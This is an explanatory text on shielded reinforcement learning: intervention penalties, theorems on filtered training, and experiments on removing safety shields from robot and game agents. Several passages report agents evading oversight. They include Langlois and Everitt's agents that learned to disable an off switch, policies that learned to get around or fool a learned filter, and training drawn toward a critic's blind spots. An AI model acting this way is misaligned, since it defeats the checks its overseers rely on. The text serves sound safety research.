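Now suppose the recovery policy drives the detour better than the task policy can, and a correction is worth 7.5. The task policy then earns the most reward by proposing the shortcut and being corrected by the shield, but it would actually take the shortcut if the shield were removed. With relabelling alone, a better recovery policy can therefore produce a less cautious task policy.

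### Adding an intervention penalty

An intervention penalty breaks the tie between recovery and the detour. The penalty must exceed the value of recovery minus the value of the detour, so any positive penalty is enough when both are worth 7. A penalty of 2 also stops the task policy from relying on the better recovery policy, because it reduces the value of recovery from 7.5 to 5.5, which is less than the detour's 7.

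The alternative is to train without a shield and penalize falls. Only one crossing in five ends in a fall, so the penalty would have to exceed 5 to cancel the shortcut's lead of 1. The robot would also have to fall to learn. The intervention penalty applies to every blocked proposal, so it can be smaller, and the robot can learn from it without falling.

For continuous actions, a fixed penalty separates safe from unsafe proposals but leaves the unsafe region flat, since proposals of 0.4 and 1.0 both cost 2. Markgraf and colleagues describe a common choice that grows with the size of the correction:

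$$\text{penalty} = w\,\lVert a - a_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

With *w* = 1, the penalty is 0.49 for proposing 1.0 and 0.01 for proposing 0.4. The penalty's slope now steers proposals back toward the permitted range, although it becomes very small near the edge of that range. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with such a penalty often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none.

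The penalty also changes the objective, so designers have to tune *w*. If the ledge robot still proposes the shortcut half the time, approaching the ledge is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6 instead of 7. A third route worth 6.5 then looks better, so the robot may stop visiting the ledge before it learns to propose the detour there.

### Learning the critic's mistakes

At a second ledge, the shortcut is just as dangerous, but the safety critic estimates its risk at only 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. The proposed and executed actions are therefore the same, no penalty applies, and all three ways of recording give the shortcut a value of 8. That value already accounts for the robot's falls, so they do not lower it further, and the task policy does not learn to avoid the danger the critic missed.

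The task policy can also learn from the critic's false alarms. Suppose a harmless ramp is worth 9, but the critic gives it a risk of 0.3. The shield replaces the ramp with the detour, and with the penalty the ramp's learned value drops to 5, so the task policy learns to avoid a route that was safe and better than the detour.

The robot will prefer the second ledge, where it can earn a reward of 8. Training on reward therefore draws the policy toward places where the critic underestimates the risk.

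Langlois and Everitt studied a more direct way around a supervisor. In a small simulated grid, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning, which learned from executed actions, left the switch alone. Those trained with evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the reward they earn, learned to disable it. In a second grid, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made later moves partly random. The Q-learning agents drank the whisky, and the evolution strategies agents avoided it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions therefore doesn't learn to escape supervision or to avoid impairment.

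Langlois and Everitt add that Q-learning would also take such changes into account if it learned from the action before modification. Relabelling makes it do so, which lets the policy learn to avoid interventions that reduce its reward, but also to get around the shield. Langlois and Everitt mention earlier experiments in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

A critic that keeps training can correct a blind spot. Falls at the second ledge push the critic's score there toward 0.2, and the shield starts to intervene. The task policy may adapt more slowly. If half the stored records of the shortcut date from before the change, relabelling gives the shortcut an average value of 7.5, still more than the detour. A penalty of 2 on the new records lowers that average to 6.5, and the policy switches to the detour sooner.

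### When filtering costs no final performance

In Oh and colleagues' theorem about training behind a perfect filter, the agent must never enter a forbidden state. The safe set is the largest set of non-forbidden states in which some policy can keep the agent forever with certainty. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in this set. A perfect filter φ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged.

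The theorem has four premises:

- The safe set is not empty, and it meets some technical conditions.
- Every training episode starts inside the safe set.
- The dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, and it does not change over time either.

Three conclusions follow. The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the task policy proposes. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges behind the filter, as long as its usual conditions on step sizes and exploration still hold. Finally, a task policy that is nearly optimal behind the filter performs nearly as well as the best policy that never violates the requirement, as long as it runs through the same filter.

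The last conclusion comes from comparing two equations. The best return behind the filter satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)] \right\}$$

while the best return of any safe policy satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] \right\}$$

In the first equation, *a* ranges over all actions, but φ(*s*, *a*) is always a safe action because the filter replaces unsafe ones. Every safe action is also a possible output, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged. The choice in both equations is therefore among the same executed actions. With γ below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the two solutions are the same.

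At the ledge, the shortcut is unsafe in this strict sense. The best safe return is 7, and the filtered agent also gets 7. "No loss of performance" means no loss compared with the best safe policy, so the shortcut's return of 8 is excluded. The theorem concerns only the shielded policy, so it holds even if the task policy proposes the shortcut on every visit. The learner in the theorem receives the proposed action together with the filtered outcome, as in relabelling.

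The simulated car experiments also compared returns with the simulating filter, which prevented all violations, and the learned filter, which prevented some. In the task with a goal among pillars, agents trained with either filter reached nearly identical final returns. In the circling task, agents learned faster and earned higher returns with the simulating filter than with the learned filter or no filter. Oh and colleagues suggest that this was because the agent had to drive fast near the wall to earn reward, and the filter prevented many useless crashes during training. In both tasks, final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the two methods without a filter.

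Filtering did not hurt in these two tasks. It is unclear whether the agents were optimal, because they were compared with other trained agents and the best safe return is unknown. Oh and colleagues also tested several thresholds for the learned monitor and used the ones with the highest returns and fewest violations.

One of the unfiltered agents committed violations less often as training went on. Each violation ended the episode, and the agent lost the rewards it could still have earned, so it had an incentive to learn caution. An agent behind a good filter rarely loses rewards this way.

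### Which premises a learned shield breaks

A learned shield is an imperfect filter. When it misses a hazard, it lets an unsafe action through, and the agent may not stay safe. It can also block a safe action needlessly, and then the best return the agent can earn with the shield may be lower than the best safe return. If the robot's shield always blocks the harmless ramp, the robot earns at most 7 however long it trains, although a safe policy could earn 9.

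Even with an accurate critic, the filter is imperfect if the risk threshold is above zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield allows an action that leads to a fall one time in twenty, which counts as unsafe under the theorem. Setting the threshold to zero may not help. If a gust of wind could knock the robot over anywhere, no state is certain to remain safe, so the safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

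Most of the shields that learn during task training also violate the premise that the filter stays fixed. Training the shield first and then freezing it, as Oh and colleagues did, restores this premise but leaves the critic's errors uncorrected. The premise about starting states is also hard to check, because a learned critic can only estimate whether a state is in the safe set.

The theorem does not quantify the performance lost when a premise is only approximately true. The simulating filter in the experiments was not perfect, since it rejected any action from which its learned fallback could not stop the car within 100 steps. It was safe but possibly too strict, and the agents still did well. This is encouraging for similar tasks but does not bound the loss in others.

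### Training with a filter that stays in place

If the shield will remain on after training, the task policy has to work well with the shield but does not have to be safe alone. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four-legged robots playing a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. In the symmetric version, two robots start at opposite ends, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In an asymmetric version, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

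The S2C method first trains a safety critic and a recovery policy against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. These two form a filter that searches for a safe action close to the one the task policy proposes and uses the recovery policy if it finds none. The task policies then learn with the filter on, by playing against each other and against earlier versions of themselves. They receive no information about the filter and no penalty when it intervenes. The same filter stays on in all later games.

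Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that train a single policy for both safety and winning. They also tested those policies with S2C's filter added only after training. Arrows in the table show the change from adding the filter. Each percentage covers 31,200 simulated games and is an average over five training runs.

| Training method | Symmetric, won | Symmetric, safe | Asymmetric, won | Asymmetric, safe |
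|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| End the episode at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

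In the symmetric game, the added filter made all four methods safer and hardly changed their win rates. In the asymmetric game, it reduced the win rates of three methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never trained with the filter and repeatedly proposed unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. They argue that their own policies learned strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions by the filter.

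The ledge example suggests why this could happen without a penalty. An intervention in the middle of an attack makes the robot lose time and ground, so it is probably worth less than a safe move the policy chooses itself, as in the case where recovery is worth 6 and the detour 7. In a task where interventions did not lower the return, the same training would not teach the policy to avoid them.

Better practice may also explain part of S2C's lead. Wu and colleagues observed that feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training with the filter, because it kept the robots on their feet while they tried new moves. The evidence for the cooperation argument is mainly win rates. Comparing how often the filter intervened for each policy would test that argument more directly.

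Wu and colleagues also extend Oh and colleagues' theorem to two-player games. Suppose both players train behind perfect filters until neither can gain by changing its policy. Then neither can gain by switching to any other safe policy in the original game, because a perfect filter would have let that policy's actions through during training. The theorem does not cover opponents that ignore safety, but some of the simulated opponents did so. Against S2C, the strongest simulated opponent's win rate was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the other methods, the corresponding margin was 54 to 75 points.

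On a physical robot, S2C played ten rounds in each role against a human. As the attacker, it scored in seven rounds and stayed safe in eight. As the defender, it held out in seven and stayed safe in nine. The next best method scored in five rounds and held out in six, a small difference with so few trials. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes perfect filters. Their learned filter was not perfect, since one game in ten in the symmetric simulation still included a violation. S2C's filter was on in every game, so these results do not show how its task policies would behave without it.

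## What happens when the shield is removed

Designers have practical reasons to switch a shield off after training. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that a shield may depend on resources available only during training, such as planning that needs a lot of computing power. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield can be too cautious, and that a policy is easier to verify formally when the analysis can leave out the shield.

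### What a removal test needs

To test whether safe behaviour persists without the shield, researchers train the task policy with the shield on, freeze it, and run it in the same environment with the shield off. The safety critic cannot replace this test, because a critic trained on shielded behaviour estimates only the risk with the shield in place.

The test has to count violations as well as return, because return alone can make removing the shield look like an improvement. If the ledge robot still prefers the shortcut, removing the shield raises its expected reward from 7 to 8, but the robot now falls on one visit in five.

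The test also has to include states where the shield used to intervene. Suppose the robot comes to the ledge in one episode in 50, always takes the shortcut, and falls one time in five when it does. It then falls in 0.4 per cent of episodes, and there is a 67 per cent chance that 100 test episodes pass without a fall. If all 100 episodes start at the ledge, about 20 end in a fall.

A policy may commit violations without its shield simply because the task is difficult, so the test needs a comparison policy trained without a shield but with the same algorithm, reward and amount of experience. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated player that has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. The player lost 1 point for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball die. When trained without a shield, it learned to use only about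 48 hits in two minutes, but it was not safe despite the large penalty. If a player trained with a shield also let the ball die occasionally after the shield was removed, the shield would not necessarily be the cause.

The effect of removing the shield also depends on whether it was learned or computed from a given model. A learned critic can miss a hazard, and the task policy then has no intervention there to learn from.

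### An intervention rule for policies that will act alone

Wagener and colleagues designed their method, SAILR, so that the task policy can work without the shield after training. The fallback $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ is a given policy, such as braking. The monitor, which can be learned or computed from a model, compares two risks and intervenes if

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{risk}}(s,\pi_{\text{rec}}) > \eta$$

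The first term is the risk if the agent takes the proposed action and the fallback controls every later step. The second is the risk if the fallback takes over at once. Their difference, called the advantage, is the extra risk of letting the task policy act for one more step. η is the largest advantage the rule allows.

At the ledge, the shortcut has a risk of 0.2 and the detour a risk of 0. With η = 0.1, the advantage rule blocks the shortcut, as would an ordinary threshold of 0.1. The two rules differ when the fallback is also risky. Suppose the robot is sliding toward the edge, the fallback fails with probability 0.6, and no action is safer. The ordinary threshold then blocks every action, while the advantage rule allows any action with a risk of up to 0.7. Wagener and colleagues argue that the shield should let the agent explore where the fallback is useless for safety.

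When the rule intervenes, the fallback takes control, but the task policy's record of the run ends with the proposed action and a penalty. With a penalty of 1, the shortcut is worth −1 and the detour 7, however well the fallback drives. Plain relabelling would instead credit the shortcut with the reward the fallback earns.

Wagener and colleagues describe a method by Turchetta and colleagues (2020) as the closest earlier work. It also discourages the agent from triggering interventions, but it has no performance guarantee and relies on algorithms for training under cost constraints, which are harder to run reliably.

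A penalty for interventions can fail if the shield leaves the agent no permitted action. Suppose one route earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the shield blocks every action, while the other route earns nothing and is safe. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1, the first route is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the policy learns to take it. Without the shield, that policy ends in a violation every time.

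A penalty of 2 would fix this example by lowering the route's value to −0.8. But if the blocked state came ten steps after the reward, discounting would reduce the penalty to about 0.7, and the route would again have a positive value. No fixed penalty works in every environment, and very large penalties make learning unstable.

The advantage rule avoids the problem because it never blocks every action, whereas an ordinary risk threshold may block them all. The least risky action in a state cannot be riskier than the fallback's choice, so its advantage is zero or less.

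### A bound for the bare policy

Until the task policy first proposes an action that the shield would block, it behaves the same way with and without the shield. Every violation by the bare policy therefore either happens under the shield as well or comes after a proposal that the shield would have blocked:

$$p_{\text{bare}} \le p_{\text{shielded}} + p_{\text{block}}$$

The first two symbols are the probabilities of a violation without and with the shield, and $p_{\text{block}}$ is the probability that the shield blocks at least one of the policy's proposals in a run.

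This step of the proof does not require an accurate critic, so designers can apply it to any shield of this kind before removing the shield. Suppose the shield intervened in 12 of 1,000 runs, and a violation occurred in 3 of the others. Without the shield, at most 15 runs could have ended in a violation, so the bare policy's violation rate is at most about 1.5 per cent, apart from sampling error. If the shield intervenes in most runs, this limit is too high to be useful.

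Training with the penalty keeps $p_{\text{block}}$ small. Imagine a second policy that copies the task policy but replaces each blocked proposal with a permitted action. It avoids the penalty *b* and, as long as rewards are never negative, loses nothing in exchange. The best possible return in training therefore exceeds the task policy's return by at least *b* times $p_{\text{block}}$. If training ends within *g* of the best return, then

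$$p_{\text{block}} \le \frac{g}{b}$$

The risk under the shield depends on the critic and the fallback. Combining all the parts gives

$$p_{\text{bare}} \le Q_0 + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{g}{b}$$

Here $Q_0$ is the critic's score for letting the fallback act from the start of a run. The slack σ is the largest amount by which any of the critic's scores falls short of what its recursive equation requires. At each step, an allowed action can add at most η of extra risk, and critic error can add at most σ. Dividing by 1 − γ sums these amounts over the run. All the probabilities are discounted, so later violations count for less.

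The experiments used γ = 0.99, which multiplies σ + η by 100. With a learned critic, η was 0.08, which alone adds 8 to the bound on a probability, although no probability can exceed 1. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound for the shielded policy, but that bound is still 0.89 even with a perfect critic and a fallback that never fails. Errors of up to 0.001 in the critic's scores can raise σ by about 0.002, which adds 0.2 to the bound.

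The last term requires training to come very close to the optimum. If each step earns at most 1, returns can reach 100, and a policy 1 per cent short of that has *g* = 1. With a penalty of 1, the theorem then allows a violation in every run.

The bare policy can be much safer than the bound implies. If the ledge robot proposes the shortcut on 5 per cent of visits, its average return in training is 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 1 = 6.6. This is 0.4 below the best, so the last term is 0.4, but without the shield the robot falls on only 1 per cent of visits.

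There is also a limit on how much reward the bare policy gives up compared with the best policy for the task:

$$\text{loss} \le \left(b + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) p^*_{\text{block}} + g$$

where $p^*_{\text{block}}$ is the probability that the shield would have blocked the best policy at some point. If that probability is 0.01, with *b* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first term is about 1. A larger penalty tightens the safety bound but loosens this one.

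### Safe training and an unsafe result

Wagener and colleagues tested policies without the shield on two simulated tasks. In one, a point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line, so it could not follow the whole circle. The fallback policy braked until the robot stopped. One version of the shield used a learned critic, and the other two simulated the fallback in a given model with either the correct mass or half of it.

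Wagener and colleagues trained the learned critic on ideal data, with ten million examples spread evenly over all states and actions so that no region was left out. For each example, they executed the action, let the fallback policy brake and recorded the cost. They compared SAILR with three methods that limit expected violations during training, one of which also filtered actions with a conservative critic like that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. Over ten runs per method, all three versions of SAILR had fewer training violations than these methods, and their policies were safer and earned more reward when run without the shield.

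The learned critic succeeded partly because its cost signal used a known safety margin. The signal rose gradually as the robot came within 0.5 of the boundary, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the boundary. When Wagener and colleagues used the plain 0-or-1 violation signal, only the version with the correct model combined safe training with a high return after the shield was removed. The learned critic and the model with the wrong mass were too inaccurate.

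In the other task, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah had to run fast while keeping one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. Here both kinds of shield used a model they were given. One predicted the height one step ahead and intervened if that height fell outside a slightly narrower range. The other planned 16 steps ahead.

With one-step prediction, the runner committed no violations during training, but its policy was consistently unsafe without the shield. Policies trained with the planning shield were consistently safe after it was removed, even when the model had the wrong mass.

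Wagener and colleagues suspect that the one-step shield sometimes blocked every available action. It may have predicted violations too late for any action to prevent them. The runner could then have learned to collect reward at high speed and accept the penalty at the end, as in the example of the two routes. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the shields also differed in how far ahead they predicted.

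The penalty for an intervention was only 0.1 in the main experiment. When Wagener and colleagues raised it, the bare policies became safer and learned caution sooner, but they earned less reward. This happened with both kinds of shield.

### A drone that depended on its filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how a policy's return changes when its filter is removed. A simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, earning up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the path. It also had to stay inside a box 5 per cent smaller than the path, so following the path exactly would violate this constraint.

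The filter used given equations of motion and a bound on their error to search for the smallest change to the proposed action that would keep the drone safe over the next 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and bring it to a state from which a known controller could keep it safe. The learner stored the proposed action and received a penalty equal to a weight times the squared size of the correction. Other policies trained without the filter and received a fixed penalty for each violation.

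The table shows average returns over five training runs and 100 starting points:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
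| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policies with correction weights of 0.1 and 1 had the highest returns when the filter was on, but they could hardly follow the path without it. A return of 11.2 is about what a drone would get by staying 1.2 metres from the path for the whole flight. These policies had evidently learned to rely on the filter's corrections to follow the path.

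With a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but it varied more without it, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14. With the filter on, the return was less than 2 per cent lower than with a weight of 1. A designer who tuned the weight only for performance with the filter on would have picked 1 and ended up with a policy that fails when the filter is removed.

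Every policy violated the constraints once the filter was off, including those whose return did not change. The number of violations fell as either kind of penalty grew. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even when training penalizes corrections.

The policies trained without the filter had some of the highest returns when tested without it, but this doesn't show that they were safe, because part of that reward probably came from flying outside the permitted box. During training, they violated the constraints in 67 to 83 per cent of steps, compared with about 0.2 per cent for policies trained with the filter.

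These policies also lost 8 to 22 points when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added the filter after training. Brorholt and colleagues, who estimated their shields by sampling a given simulator, likewise found that a shield worked better when used from the start of training than when added at deployment. A policy adapts to the conditions it trains under, so adding or removing a shield afterward can hurt its performance.

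### Snakes that crashed less without a shield in training

The drone study reports how often the bare policies violated their constraints but focuses on return. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, asked directly whether training under a shield produces a safe policy. They used a version of the computer game Snake in which two snakes compete to eat apples of their own colour. A snake can also win by making the other crash into it.

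The shield was computed from a given model of the game. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the probability of a collision for each direction the snake could take at the next crossing, assuming it makes the safest choices afterwards. The shield blocks directions whose risk is above a threshold, but always permits the safest one.

An ordinary shield of this kind gives the learner no information about blocked actions. Könighofer and colleagues compared it with an "informed shield", which gives the learner a reward of −100 for every blocked action, even though the snake never executes that action. They tested the informed shield with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5.

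Two kinds of agent, cautious and reckless, trained for 270,000 steps each. After every 10,000 steps, the current policy played 1,000 games without a shield. The cautious agent earned most of its reward by eating apples, while the reckless agent had an incentive to cut off its opponent, which meant getting close to it. For both kinds, the version trained without a shield crashed least in these games, and the difference was larger for the reckless agent.

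After training, the reckless agents played another 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without one. During the shielded games, the threshold was 0.01 for all of them:

| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield | Reward without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 78.1 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 906 | 698 | 39.1 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 919 | 776 | 60.3 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 925 | 741 | 45.1 |

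All four agents did about equally well with the shield on. When it was removed, the agent trained without a shield had 43 fewer wins and the agent trained with the ordinary shield had 208 fewer. The agent trained with the strict informed shield had 143 fewer, so the penalties helped but closed less than half of the gap in unshielded wins. The table has only one figure for each kind of training, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

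Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties come too early. The informed shield punishes an action that might lead to a collision several moves later, while an agent without a shield is punished for the move that causes the crash. The longer gap between action and crash may make it harder to learn what is dangerous.

The two informed shields allow a rough test of this explanation. The permissive shield, with a threshold of 0.5, penalizes only moves that will probably end in a collision, and these tend to come shortly before it. If distance were the main problem, the agent trained with this shield should have learned more than the one trained with the strict shield. Instead, it won fewer games without the shield, 741 compared with 776. The test is only rough because the permissive shield also penalizes fewer moves.

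Another explanation fits the ranking better. An agent that trains behind a shield learns how good each position is when the shield will protect it later. Suppose a corridor leads to a crossing with only one safe exit. The snake always takes that exit while the shield is on, so the corridor seems harmless. The corridor becomes dangerous once the shield is removed, because the snake may then pick the wrong exit.

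A permissive shield lets the snake into many such corridors and rescues it at the last moment, while a strict informed shield penalizes it for entering some of them. This could explain why the permissive shield produced the less safe of the two informed agents, and why removing the shield hurt the reckless agent more, since that agent spent more time close to its opponent. Counting how often each agent enters corridors with only one safe exit without its shield could test this explanation.

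The ordinary shield did worst because its agent had no data on blocked moves, so the network's value estimates for those moves were guesses. The agent trained without a shield learned the real consequences of its moves, but only by crashing repeatedly during training, which is acceptable in a computer game but not on a physical robot.

### Removing the shield gradually

If a policy fails without its shield because it has never had to act without one, removing the shield in stages might help. Carr and colleagues studied this for agents that observe only part of their surroundings. They compute the shield from a given but incomplete model, which must include every possible transition but need not include their probabilities.

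The shield keeps a list of all states the environment could be in, given the actions and observations so far. It permits an action only if, for every list that could result, the agent still has a way to avoid all forbidden states and eventually reach its goal. For example, a robot that cannot tell which of two corridors it is in may only make moves that are safe in both.

Carr and colleagues report that agents stay safe after initial training with the shield, and that they can learn to imitate the shield while it is slowly disabled. The agents also keep the performance gains from shielded training. In the Snake experiments, the shield was removed all at once and the agent had no chance to adapt, which may explain why those results seem to conflict with these.

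One of their examples shows why removing the shield abruptly can be risky. An agent can enter three regions from its starting point. The first is a dead end, the second leads safely to the goal, and the third carries a small chance of disaster. The shield permits only the second region, so the agent learns the task quickly. But it never enters the other two, and if its learning algorithm compares only permitted actions, it learns no reason to avoid them once the shield is gone.

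Removing the shield gradually would fill this gap with real experience. Suppose the ledge robot proposes the shortcut on half of its visits. If the designers switch the shield off completely, the robot falls on 10 per cent of visits. If they switch it off on only one visit in ten, the robot falls on 1 per cent of visits and still collects records of what happens when it takes the shortcut.

With the original reward, the robot learns from these records that the shortcut is worth 8 and the detour 7, so it becomes less cautious as the shield is removed. If each fall also subtracts 10 points, the shortcut is worth only 6 and the robot learns to take the detour. Gradual removal can therefore teach caution only if the reward penalizes violations heavily enough.

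Removing the shield also requires some tolerance for accidents. Carr and colleagues recommend disabling the shield when it is too conservative, for example when entering some of the forbidden states would be "unfortunate but not safety-critical". The designers can then let the agent learn from a few mistakes. If a single violation would destroy the robot, the shield has to stay on, or the last stage of training has to happen in a simulator.

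### Removing a learned shield

There is less direct evidence on learned shields. In Wagener and colleagues' test with the point robot, the critic was learned from data covering every region, but the fallback was not learned. Wang, Yuan and Ren trained a robot among pillars with both a learned critic and a learned recovery policy. With the shield removed, its safety cost was about half that of a robot trained without a shield.

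In Snake, by contrast, training under a shield made the policy less safe once the shield was removed than training without one. The unshielded policies' rewards are a more plausible explanation for this difference than the quality of the shields, since the Snake shield had an exact model of the game. The unshielded snake lost 100 points whenever it lost a game, so it had a strong incentive to learn caution. Wang, Yuan and Ren report reward and safety cost separately, which suggests that their unshielded robot lost no reward by entering unsafe areas. If so, almost any influence from a shield would have made the robot safer.

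A fair comparison would therefore include two policies trained without a shield, one with the plain task reward and one with a penalty for violations. The first would show whether a policy learns any caution from shielded training, and the second whether it learns more than it would from a penalty.

Published experiments on shields that work in a latent state don't settle what happens when a policy trained under the shield runs without it. He et al. most likely kept their shield on during testing, and Goodall and Belardinelli counted violations during shielded training. Nakamura et al. ran task policies without their filter, but those policies had not trained under it.

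A removal test can also make a poor learned shield look good. If the critic fails to detect the danger at a ledge, the robot falls equally often with and without the shield. The difference between the two rates is zero, which could be mistaken for evidence that the policy fully retained safe behavior after the shield was removed. The policy has retained safe behavior only if it avoids the hazard in both conditions, so evaluators have to report both violation rates and measure them from real outcomes instead of the critic's scores.
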